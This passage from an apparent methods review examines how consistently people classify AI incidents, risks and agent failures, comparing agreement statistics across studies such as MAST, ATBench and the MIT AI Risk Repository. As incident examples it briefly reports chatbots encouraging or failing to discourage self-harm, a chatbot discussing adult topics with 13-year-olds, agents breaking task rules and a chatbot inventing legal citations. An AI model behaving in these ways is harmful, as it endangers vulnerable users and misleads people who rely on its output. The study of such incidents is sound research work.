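Measured agreement would rise noticeably even if coders accepted a model's suggestions without much thought on a fairly small share of incidents. In the earlier example, two coders match on 80% of incidents when they judge intent, with a kappa of 0.60. Suppose a model now suggests an answer for every incident, and both coders accept its suggestions in this way on the same 35% of them. If those suggestions split evenly between yes and no, the coders match on all of that 35% and on 80% of the rest, which makes 87% overall. Kappa rises to 0.74,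 the same as in RiskNet, although neither coder has become better at judging intent.

This example shows what could have happened in RiskNet, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. A suggested label can improve coding by pointing an expert to a category or piece of evidence they would have missed. It can also reduce agreement if one expert accepts a wrong suggestion and the other corrects it. The experts also probably changed many of the suggested labels, because when the team tested models that worked from written instructions alone, they matched the finished risk levels only about half the time. This inference assumes that the model that wrote the first labels was no better.

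The team's validation work includes no comparison with experts who worked without suggestions, so the size of the effect in RiskNet is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving experts suggested labels for a random half of the incidents and none for the other half, then comparing agreement on the two halves. They could also plant wrong suggestions. If experts left many of them in place, some of their agreement on the other incidents would probably be deference to the model as well.

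Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) decided not to publish an agreement statistic for *The Agent Incident Registry*, which contains 487 records about AI agents (systems that take actions such as running commands or sending emails). One person made or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked every record but could see those labels, so the team did not count the check as independent annotation.

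This was sensible, because a coefficient from that exercise would have measured how often the reviewer objected to a label. People often accept a doubtful label they would not have chosen themselves.

Kumar and colleagues instead tested how much one of their results depended on doubtful labels. They marked 113 records as debatable on causal role, for example whether an agent had acted by itself or a person had acted on its output. By their own labels, agents acted in 380 records, and 33% of those involved real harm. They then reassigned the debatable records to make this share as low and as high as possible, which gave a range of 27% to 42%. This range is more informative than a kappa because it applies directly to a figure readers might quote, but it covers only the labels that the team recognised as debatable.

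### Tests by the people who wrote the taxonomy

Some teams measure agreement to improve a taxonomy while still writing it. AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, which more than 25 volunteers helped develop, has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds of testing between February and April 2024. The volunteers produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, which they chose at random or because the cases clearly differed from one another. After each round they compared their answers, discussed the definitions and revised the taxonomy.

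The group built a tool that displays the annotators' choices as a diagram and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. It planned to measure progress by average alpha, which it expected to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. Its account of the testing gives no alpha values, so readers cannot tell whether alpha rose.

The values would have been hard to compare with those from other studies anyway. Alpha requires several items because it compares disagreement within items with disagreement across all of them. To calculate it for one incident, the tool must treat something else as the items, presumably the categories of harm. The result would show whether annotators picked out the same harms in that story, whereas Jiao and colleagues' alpha measures whether coders can tell one incident's harm from another's.

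Alpha could have risen without the definitions becoming clearer, because the volunteers were revising the taxonomy to suit the incidents they had just discussed and getting used to one another's way of thinking. There were fewer incidents than specific harms, so many of the 69 harms probably got little testing. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tried the taxonomy. A better test would be to have newcomers apply the finished version to incidents the group had never discussed.

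A pilot of a taxonomy for AI security incidents has the same limitation but does include figures. AI security incidents are those that compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and lead to harm. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), two authors coded 16 incidents, and the team then made several changes to the questions, sections and explanations. Three authors used the revised version to tag five more incidents. The average Jaccard index was 0.71, and individual incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78.

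For example, if two coders each give an incident 12 tags and share ten of them, they have used 14 different tags in total, so the Jaccard index is 10/14, or 0.71. Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement. The index does not correct for chance, but that matters less here than it would for a short list of categories, because coders wrote many of the tags in their own words and would rarely produce the same one by luck. More importantly, the paper does not explain how the team decided whether two differently worded tags meant the same thing.

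The coders disagreed most about harm, and two of the three knew much less about that subject than the third. The team concluded that coders need guidelines, which seems right. The disagreement also suggests that the average of 0.71 might have been lower with coders unfamiliar with the taxonomy, since even some of the people who wrote it struggled with part of it.

### Double coding without a coefficient

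CSET's double coding of incidents in the AI Incident Database should be among the best evidence on how far coders agree. The database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes the procedure and invites readers to report mistakes, but gives no measure of how often the two annotators agreed.

Paeth and colleagues, one of whom helped to design the CSET taxonomy, say that it was meant partly to reduce variation between annotators. The designers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the essential details. Paeth and colleagues report that these changes reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Without figures from before and after the changes, the size of the improvement is unknown.

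Outside researchers could calculate the agreement themselves, because the database publishes each annotator's labels separately. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET taxonomy labels, compared with 150 in Jiao and colleagues' reliability sample. Researchers would match the two sets of answers for each incident and calculate agreement for each question. Krippendorff's alpha would suit this task, since it works even when different pairs of annotators coded different incidents.

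Researchers would first need to establish whether the published labels are the annotators' original answers or include corrections made after review, which would make agreement look better than it was. They would also need to decide how to treat "maybe", which many of the questions allow. If one annotator answers "yes" and the other "maybe", researchers could count this as a full or partial disagreement, and the choice might make a considerable difference.

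Agreement figures for individual questions would also help to find faults in the codebook. One question is whether developers, producers or researchers tested the system in operational conditions, meaning real use. Under its definition, annotators should first answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, and then "no" in the same case. This looks like a copying error from the previous question. An annotator who followed the question and one who followed the first line of the definition would give opposite answers about the same test. A low coefficient for that question would probably have exposed the mistake quickly.

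For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two researchers coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC databases. They trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. Their description of this procedure includes no agreement coefficient and no reason for leaving one out, though they could have calculated one from the labels they brought to each meeting.

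Two of Li and colleagues' coding rules make the missing figure more important. Coders recorded at most two harms per incident and kept the most severe if there were more. They therefore had to judge severity, on which reviewers in the MIT pilot had a weighted kappa of only 0.31. Coders also assumed the worst if it was unclear whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Jiao and colleagues' coders made a related judgement when they flagged worst cases, and kappa for that flag was 0.58.

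*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC. For five weeks, two researchers independently coded the same batch of reports, then met to resolve their differences and to revise or add codes. The paper's description of its method gives no agreement coefficient. A coefficient for the whole period would have been hard to interpret because the codes kept changing, but the researchers could still have measured agreement by independently coding a new sample with the final codebook.

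Some qualitative researchers defend consensus coding, and it may well produce better labels than either coder would alone. But the finished dataset doesn't show which categories the coders agreed on immediately and which they argued about repeatedly.

### What can be compared

| Study | Incidents | Coders | What they classified | Agreement | Measured before discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
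| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10 | 2 | Severity (ten scores per incident) | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Yes |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10 | 2 | EU AI Act risk level | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | 2 | Harm category | Alpha 0.73 | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | 2 | Failure mode | Alpha 0.67 | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | 2 | Worst-case flag | Kappa 0.58 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,285 | 2 per incident | Risk level, cause and domain together | Kappa 0.74 | Not stated; experts revised a model's labels |
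| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 | 3 | Tags for security incidents | Jaccard 0.71 | Not stated |

Ranking these studies by their coefficients would mean very little. The Jaccard index and weighted kappa are on different scales from ordinary kappa and alpha, and even studies that use the same coefficient are hard to compare if they have different numbers of categories. For example, coders who match on 80% of incidents have a kappa of 0.60 with two equally common categories and 0.77 with eight equally common ones.

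The studies also gave their coders different material. The MIT reviewers read original reports, while the RiskNet experts worked from summaries, which may have left out details that coders would disagree about. The MIT pilot deliberately included every domain, so rare kinds of incident made up a larger share of its sample than of the database. Jiao and colleagues sampled at random, but only from incidents involving children, so their results may not apply to crashes, wrongful arrests or failures in banking software.

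The MIT pilot and RiskNet both used EU risk level, but their agreement figures of 0.56 and 0.74 don't show that the RiskNet experts agreed more about it. The RiskNet figure also covers cause and domain, so agreement on risk level alone could be higher or lower than 0.56.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the coders and incidents stay the same, though the samples may still be too small. In the MIT pilot, a different rating on one incident could change the 0.56 figure considerably, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.56 is only weak evidence that people find severity harder to judge than regulatory risk.

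The child-incident study is probably the best evidence so far, because its coders worked independently on a random sample and their agreement was calculated before they discussed their choices. It suggests that two trained coders who share a codebook will put roughly one incident in five under different broad categories of harm. It is unknown whether coders outside the project would agree as often.

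Even that figure is for labels that coders assigned on their own, while most of these teams publish labels that two people have agreed on or a third has settled. The published labels may be more reliable than the coefficients suggest. To find out, a team would need to have a second pair of coders classify the same incidents and agree on labels, then compare those labels with the first pair's. None of the procedures described here does this.

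## How far people agree on risks, hazardous outputs and agent failures

Coders can check what happened in an incident, but a risk has no outcome to check, so they must work from a description, often a single sentence, and imagine the rest. Many descriptions also involve several causes at once. For example, a warning that chatbots may give patients dangerous advice could describe a risk from developers who trained the chatbot badly, from the chatbot itself or from patients who trust it too much.

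People agree much more on some of these judgements than on others. Published figures range from a weighted kappa of 0.09 for rating the severity of imagined harms to an alpha of 0.97 for identifying the type of harm in short summaries of news stories.

### Risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository

By March 2025 the MIT AI Risk Repository contained 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that one author extracted each risk and another coded it, consulting the team when necessary. Because only one person coded each risk, agreement between coders cannot be measured.

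They do report agreement on an earlier step, choosing which papers to include. Two authors screened the same 23 search results and agreed on 21. They also double-checked a tenth of the full texts and found no disagreements. Neither result shows whether two people would put a risk in the same category.

Coders followed a rule of classifying each risk as the source presented it, without guessing what the writers meant. This probably made their work more consistent. Two coders who read that "the model generates" biased text would probably both record the AI as the cause. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some writers use such wording when they mean to blame the developers. The rule can therefore raise reliability while lowering validity.

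This affects one of the repository's main results, that 41% of risks come from AI systems and 39% from humans. The difference is about 28 of the 1,390 risks that coders classified by cause, and Slattery and colleagues sensibly describe the two shares as roughly equal. But mistakes of this kind all shift the result in the same direction, so the human share would probably be higher if coders had gone by what the sources meant.

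Coders left the other 222 risks out of the causal taxonomy. They judged that 135 gave too little information and that 87 were not risks under the project's definition. A second coder might have left out different ones.

Coders also face a difficult choice with the domain taxonomy, because it allows only one label per risk. For example, disinformation made with AI fits both "misinformation" and "malicious actors and misuse", so they have to pick the more relevant label.

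The team could measure all this with fairly little work by having a second person code a random sample of 200 risks without seeing the first labels. If the two coders agreed on 80% of the risks, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

### Naming a harm and judging how bad it is

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects of AI reported in 16,312 news articles. This produced 47,731 summaries of harms that had occurred or that people feared. Two of the researchers independently sorted a random 1,060 summaries into the 16 middle-level categories of the AI Risk Categorization (AIR) taxonomy, which draws on government and company policies. They labelled a summary "other" if no category fitted, and grouped those summaries into 16 new categories as they went along.

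Alpha was 0.97, which implies that the two coders differed on about 3% of summaries. The highest comparable figure for incidents is 0.73, which Jiao and colleagues obtained for harm categories.

One reason for the difference is probably that each summary described a single effect in a few words. GPT-4o had therefore already done much of what coders of incidents find hard: reading a long report, deciding what the harm was and separating it from other harms in the same story.

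The coders also kept revising the definitions until the end. They had to share the new categories before they could agree on them, so the alpha probably measures agreement between two people who had already settled what each category meant. Allaham and colleagues also reviewed cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, and found that it had mostly chosen another plausible category. If many summaries fit two categories, coders who nearly always pick the same one may share an understanding that the written definitions do not convey.

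People agree much less about how likely or severe a possible harm is. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that warns developers about harms their AI applications might cause. To test it, the researchers asked 42 employees of a large technology company to list possible harms from features such as an email summariser and a maths tutor. They collected 989 harms, removed duplicates and assigned three raters to each remaining harm. The raters used a four-point scale to judge whether the harm was likely to happen to the people concerned and whether it would affect them severely.

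The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. All seven raters had worked on responsible AI and four had co-written the paper, so inexperience does not explain the low kappas. Even if the raters often gave the same score, readers can learn very little about which harms are worse from ratings with kappas this low.

Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the raters' different backgrounds and experiences, and doubt that more or better raters would remove it. That is plausible, but the raters may also have pictured different events. When participants in the same study read that a personnel department might use a toxicity detector on job applicants, some imagined it searching the applicants' social media, while another could only imagine it reading cover letters. Participants also disagreed about whether some items were harms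 at all, such as students feeling left behind because they did not use the maths tutor.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving some raters a one-line description of a harm and others a detailed scenario. If agreement rose sharply with the detailed scenario, much of the problem would lie in the descriptions. If it stayed low, the raters' values would be a more likely cause.

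Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings for each harm, which improves reliability only a little. If each kappa is treated as a correlation between raters, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of averaged scores, gives about 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity. The study found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of the harms people listed after using Farsight, but ratings this noisy could easily hide a real change.

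### Legal risk tiers and hazard labels

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by their purpose and the harm they could do. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, used the draft Act to classify 106 business systems. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators later changed the rules for the high-risk tier, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

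Counting unclear cases doesn't measure agreement, because two coders can both be certain and still choose different tiers. The MIT pilot did measure agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, but that figure comes from ten incidents. The coders also already knew what had gone wrong, whereas a company has to classify its system before anything has happened.

Safety researchers also label the hazards in what AI systems write or do. *ATBench* (2026) is a collection of step-by-step records, called traces, of what AI agents did. Each unsafe trace is labeled with the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm that could follow. Three graduate students classified 50 unsafe traces using the full definitions. They had studied agent safety but had not taken part in the final audit of the labels. On average, they matched the audited label for the source of risk on 84.7% of traces and the label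 for harm on 84.7%. Individual students matched the label for the type of failure on between 60% and 72% of traces.

These figures measure how often each student agreed with an answer key, and agreement between students could be higher or lower. Two students who each match the key on 84.7% of traces must match each other on at least 69%. For the type of failure, two students who match the key on 60% and 72% of traces could match each other on as few as 32%.

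### Why agents fail

An agent's failure has already happened, so a coder can check the outcome. But the trace may contain dozens of steps, and the coder has to decide which one went wrong and what the agent should have done instead. This gets harder when several agents work together, because one may repeat or fail to correct another's mistake.

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six experts studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specifications, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of results. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 after repeatedly coding traces, comparing their answers and revising the taxonomy.

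Agreement can be much lower before this kind of revision, as other projects show. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, which it attributes largely to borderline cases and to annotators interpreting narrow failure types differently. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail on test questions, two annotators agreed on 71.4% of one set of 21 cases before discussing the definitions, and on 88.2% afterwards when classifying the same kind of outcome. With only 21 cases, the first figure has a confidence interval of 50% to 86%, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

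For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers identified the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step at which the failure began. Their initial agreement (alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the traces until their labels were unanimous.

Agreement also depends on what coders have to look for. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 attempts at research tasks. They found it easier to agree on failures that leave evidence in files than on those that require a judgement about the agent's thinking. Results from two other papers fit this pattern. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators worked backwards from a failed software test to find the critical mistake, and kappa was 0.73. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged how well agents had worked together, and Fleiss' kappa was only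 0.398 for grounding, the stage at which agents should confirm the information they share.

These two studies are only roughly comparable because their coders, tasks and agreement coefficients differ. The *CodeTracer* annotators were the paper's own authors, and they double-coded 15% of their traces.

Better categories can improve agreement. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a panel of language models labelled agent errors with two sets of categories, using the same instructions for both. Kappa between the panel and expert labels was 0.52 with the 20 hand-written categories of an older taxonomy, TRAIL, and 0.68 with 29 categories developed from agent traces. The researchers calculated both values after grouping each set into the same three broad areas. People might respond differently, but the experiment suggests that coders can seem unreliable because of the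 categories they are given.

Annotators may disagree even when the categories are good. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a failure can have more than one reasonable diagnosis, and annotators' differences can reflect this ambiguity. For example, suppose one agent gives vague instructions and another follows them without asking for clarification. Annotators could reasonably blame either agent. Requiring them all to blame the first would raise agreement without making the diagnosis more accurate.

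### Whether outsiders agree as well as authors

Authors may agree because their definitions are clear or just because they are used to one another's thinking, so agreement among other people is better evidence that the definitions are clear.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, provide the best evidence on how reliably people outside the MAST team classify failures. They combined and adapted some of MAST's failure types into four broader categories, then applied them to 536 failures on web tasks. Three annotators with software experience practised on examples, then worked independently, choosing every category that applied and one main category.

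| What the annotators decided | Average agreement between pairs | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main category | 90% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Exact set of categories | 65% | 52% | 0.57 |
| Whether an agent broke a rule of the task | 94% | 91% | 0.70 |
| Whether agents repeated themselves or stalled | 79% | 69% | 0.37 |
| Whether a problem during the run went unresolved | 86% | 79% | 0.72 |
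| Whether plan, action and outcome were inconsistent | 88% | 83% | 0.69 |

Most of these coefficients are well below MAST's 0.88, although the annotators had training and only four categories to learn. The comparison is imperfect because Luan and colleagues used different tasks and changed the definitions, and because kappa tends to be lower with fewer categories. Still, a gap this large suggests that some of the MAST team's agreement came from working together.

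The kappa for the main category needs particular caution because at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. Agreement of 90% with a kappa of 0.62 implies that the annotators gave at least 84% of their main labels to one category, but no category has more than 38% in the final dataset. A fourth annotator revised the labels, but the reported changes are too few to explain the difference. The figures for the separate categories do not have this problem.

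The fourth annotator saw the full traces and the other three annotators' labels, and could overrule all of them. In 100 of the 536 cases, the final answer (the categories, the main category and the location of the failure) matched none of the other three annotators' answers. The fourth annotator even changed 23 of the 210 answers on which the others had agreed completely.

The changes greatly increased the share of failures labeled as involving repetition or stalling. The agreement figures imply that the first three annotators each applied that label to about 21% of failures on average, compared with 54% in the final dataset. The fourth annotator may have noticed failures that the others missed, or may have understood the category more broadly. Having a fifth person repeat the review independently could help show which explanation is right.

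*ATBench* offers a more direct comparison, because students labelled the same traces as the project's own auditors. The students reproduced most of the auditors' labels for risk and harm, but far fewer of those for type of failure. They specialised in agent safety, so journalists or regulators using the same definitions might match the auditors less often.

Other projects, like RiskNet, ask people to review existing labels. For *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in software, two reviewers accepted or rejected 180 failure labels that someone else had prepared. They agreed on 97.2%, but kappa was only 0.53. These figures imply that the reviewers agreed in rejecting about three labels and disagreed on five.

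In another part of the study, two of the paper's authors independently coded 154 traces with a finished codebook. They chose identical sets of codes for 144 (93.5%). This is much stronger evidence of reliability because neither had a proposed answer to accept, although both knew the codebook well.

*MASIF* (2026) suggests that people can agree on existing labels but find quite different failures when they search for themselves. Two annotators checked 45 traces, many of them from MAST's collection, in which a language model had already marked failures. Both annotators kept 64 of the 73 labels they reviewed, and they never both rejected the same one. Between them, they also found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five were on both annotators' lists, so their positive agreement on the missed failures was 38%.

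Many later users of MAST have a language model apply it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main type of failure. For context, it cites the MAST team's kappa of 0.77 between a language model and experts, although exact agreement and kappa are on different scales.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses MAST's original instructions and definitions but replaces the model that applies them with gpt-5-mini. By this measure, a new training method reduced coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations. MAST's experts agreed with an earlier model, which is not evidence that gpt-5-mini applies the category "coordination failure" as they did. If gpt-5-mini applied the categories consistently, it could still detect a real improvement, even if its classifications differed from the experts'.

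## Which category boundaries cause disagreement

Coders may disagree because two definitions overlap, the news reports omit a fact, the form allows only one label when several are true, or the coders have different values. Agreement coefficients measure how often coders differ but don't distinguish between these causes, which need different remedies. For example, rewriting a codebook can resolve disagreement caused by overlapping definitions but not by missing facts.

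| Cause of disagreement | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping definitions | A chatbot discusses adult topics with 13-year-olds. Did the company break a social norm or a rule? | Better rules |
| Missing facts | Students circulate fake nude images of classmates. Did they mean to hurt them? | Better evidence, if anyone can get it |
| Forced choice | A chatbot invents legal citations. Is this a software error or a legal liability? | A form with room for both answers |
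| Differing values | An automatic camera films a referee's bald head instead of the match. Was anyone harmed? | Neither, though a rule can impose an answer |

Many contested boundaries have more than one of these causes.

### Definitions that overlap

Jiao and colleagues studied incidents involving children and found that agreement was lowest on the boundary between breaches of contextual norms and breaches of governance rules, and on the boundary between improper and malicious use. A contextual norm is an expectation about what suits a particular setting. Snap put a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers call this mainly a breach of contextual norms. Their example of a breach of governance rules is Amazon, which faced action from the US Federal Trade Commission for keeping children's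 voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them.

The Amazon case is easy to classify because a regulator had identified a rule. The Snap case is harder because child-safety laws often enforce the same expectations as social norms, so a coder who knew those laws might choose governance. A better coding rule would remove most of this disagreement. For instance, coders could record a governance failure only if a court, regulator or news report names the law or policy that someone broke. But the label would then depend partly on whether a regulator had acted, so the same conduct could get different labels in different countries.

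The boundary between breaches of contextual norms and governance failures affects one of the study's main results, which failure category is largest. Breaches of contextual norms are the largest, with 398 incidents, and governance has 227. If coders reclassified 86 of those breaches as governance failures, governance would become the largest.

Some of the study's harm categories also overlap. Its codebook lists Amazon's Alexa recommending that a child touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but lists a toy telling a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm. Two coders could label similar cases differently and each cite the codebook in support.

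Rights violations are similarly divided between categories. Police handcuffed a student at a school near Baltimore after an AI system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm to the student as a loss of autonomy, under the harm type "loss of rights and freedoms", although they also have a category for human rights and civil liberties. Anyone who searched only the human rights category would miss this incident. For harm to individuals, the autonomy category contains 135 incidents and the human rights category contains two.

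### Facts that the reports omit

The boundary between improper and malicious use is hard to draw partly because it depends on intent. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use. Another coder might wonder whether every student meant to humiliate the girls or whether some saw it as a joke, and news reports about minors seldom make this clear.

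If a codebook defined malicious use by the act, making sexual images of someone without consent would always count. Coders would then agree more often, but the label would no longer describe motive.

Coders also need facts to distinguish actual harm from potential harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a victim who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice when a bank employee steps in. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), this counts as near harm, and so as an incident, if the sources document both the scam and the intervention. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually counts as an issue or an ordinary product error, so a coder who doesn't know whether anyone relied on the answer can only guess how to classify it.

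The same bank case would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, because no harm occurred. Coders who agree on every fact could still label it differently in the two databases because the rules differ. The foreword to the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) describes the definitions as an attempt to clarify the terms "without being overly prescriptive". This flexibility may have helped governments accept the definitions, but it leaves more for coders to interpret.

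An incident can also look different from one article to the next. OECD's *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) groups six news articles about companion chatbots. The monitor labels four as describing an incident and the other two as "complementary information", because those two discuss the growing use of such chatbots without reporting that anyone was harmed. Each label is reasonable for its article, but a coder who read only one of those two would not know there was an incident to classify. Having coders read all the reports together would remove this kind of disagreement.

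Some facts will stay missing even if companies have to report incidents. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have kept adequate logs, or someone may have destroyed them. They also argue that the cause of an incident is more fundamentally uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently.

### Several true labels and room for one

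When a chatbot invents legal citations, the fault is a false output and the consequence may be legal liability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) has a category for each, but its coders could choose only one. The paper's author and an engineer at Meta independently classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, including two cases of this kind, which they both labelled by consequence.

Perfect agreement on 20 incidents is weaker evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous than the paper claims. The engineer had flagged four cases as ambiguous, and another pair of coders might have labelled some by fault and others by consequence. With so few incidents, perfect agreement is also compatible with a true rate of about 84%. The simplest remedy is to ask separately about the harm and the failure behind it, as Jiao and colleagues do.

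Jiao and colleagues still allow only one failure per incident, which is a problem in the Baltimore case because two failures contributed. The handcuffing probably would not have happened if the software had not raised a false alarm, or if the school had required someone to check the image before armed police responded. Testing whether the harm would have happened without each failure can identify both as causes but cannot rank them. Jiao and colleagues tell coders to choose the most "proximal" failure, meaning the one most directly involved in the harm. They chose the software's error, although the missing check came later and they trace the severity of the outcome to the school's procedures. Another coder could apply the same rule and choose inadequate oversight.

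The same problem arises in the MIT causal taxonomy when coders decide whether a human or an AI was the main cause. In a scam that uses a cloned voice, the scammer chose to commit fraud and the AI made it convincing. Requiring coders to always name the person who chose the harmful use would produce agreement, but it would also affect trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Part of the rise may therefore come from how coders treat deliberate use of these tools.

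Allowing several labels removes the forced choice only if coders use them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which most human coders disagreed with most language models about the user's intent. Coders could assign several categories, but some treated the task as a choice of one. For example, they would label a conversation "financial harm" without considering whether it also met the definition of "non-violent crime". The sample included only conversations on which people and models disagreed, so it cannot show how common the mistake was overall. The finding still suggests that coders need training in how to use a multi-label form as well as permission to add labels.

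### Differences in values

Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. One difficult case involved a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. People would disagree about whether this was an inconvenience or caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

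Interviewing the referee might show how upset he was, but not whether embarrassment of that degree should count as harm. A codebook could exclude distress that needs no medical treatment, which would make coders more consistent without changing anyone's opinion. That rule would also exclude many of the harms that companion chatbots and fake images cause, so whether to adopt it depends on what the database is for.

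Disagreements often involve both values and missing facts. Suppose a child watches a violent video on YouTube and cries. Hoffmann and Frase point out that an observer can see the video and the tears but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child did not cry. CSET's version for AIID does not grade intangible harm by how close it came to happening, so its data mixes intangible harm that happened with harm that might have.

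Harm to society is even harder to classify. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Someone who regards political polarisation as a harm in itself would record a harm here, while someone who disagrees would not, even with better data on the recommendations.

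Severity scales have this problem at every step between levels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative adds measurable criteria to its five levels to make scoring more objective. This should help with injuries and financial losses, which coders can count, although similar cases will always fall on either side of a cutoff. If level 4 began at ten injuries, coders without hospital records could disagree about a crash that injured "about ten" people. Humiliation and loss of liberty have no natural unit, so two coders with the same facts may still choose adjacent levels. Worked examples for each level would reduce this disagreement but probably not eliminate it.

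### One event or many

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). AIID counts the scandal as one incident. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, acknowledge that each family's experience could also count as an incident. More evidence would not settle which count to use, because both describe the same facts.

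The scandal's timing is also unclear. The editors could not establish when the tax authority introduced the faulty parts of the system, and found it hard to say when the harm ended, since families remained in debt and many children went into foster care. *Incident 101* in the AI Incident Database is dated 1 September 2018, although one of its articles describes wrongful accusations going back to 2013. A chart of incidents by year would show the scandal as a single event in 2018.

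Two of the six reports attached to Incident 101 are about a different system, a welfare algorithm used by the city of Rotterdam. A variant must involve the same system, so the Rotterdam case is not one and should probably have its own record.

The database's main automated label for the scandal is unfair discrimination, and the additional labels are loss of human agency and lack of capability or robustness. None of the three refers to the families' financial losses.

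Repeated failures create similar difficulties. AIID has one record for a tunnel pile-up that involved a Tesla and another for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. It also has records for whole Russian disinformation campaigns and one for a single fake video of Ukraine's first lady. The 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor allows both kinds of record if they are useful and well supported. This is sensible for people searching the database, but anyone who counts records may count the same event twice.

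Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show that counting incidents and counting conversations can give very different results. They searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users seeking support. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but estimated that the number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 records were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and these probably account for most of the difference. Three others were safety tests, which another coder might have classified as hazards rather than incidents.

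A rule that states what to count can remove this kind of disagreement. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. There is no single correct unit, so a regulator may reasonably count faulty products while a charity counts victims.

### A teenager's suicide after months with a chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued, alleging that the chatbot had worsened his mental health and that the company lacked safeguards. Character.AI and Google disclosed a settlement with the family in January 2026, according to the timeline in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*.

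Jiao and colleagues use this case to demonstrate their codebook. They record the harm to the boy as physical, of the type "loss of life", because they code harm by its reported outcome. They label the failure "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", which is meant to capture the psychological process that led to the death. They also label the harm to society "damage to public health". They note two contributing problems that they do not count: the chatbot did not direct the boy to help when he mentioned self-harm, and a minor could have emotionally intimate conversations with it.

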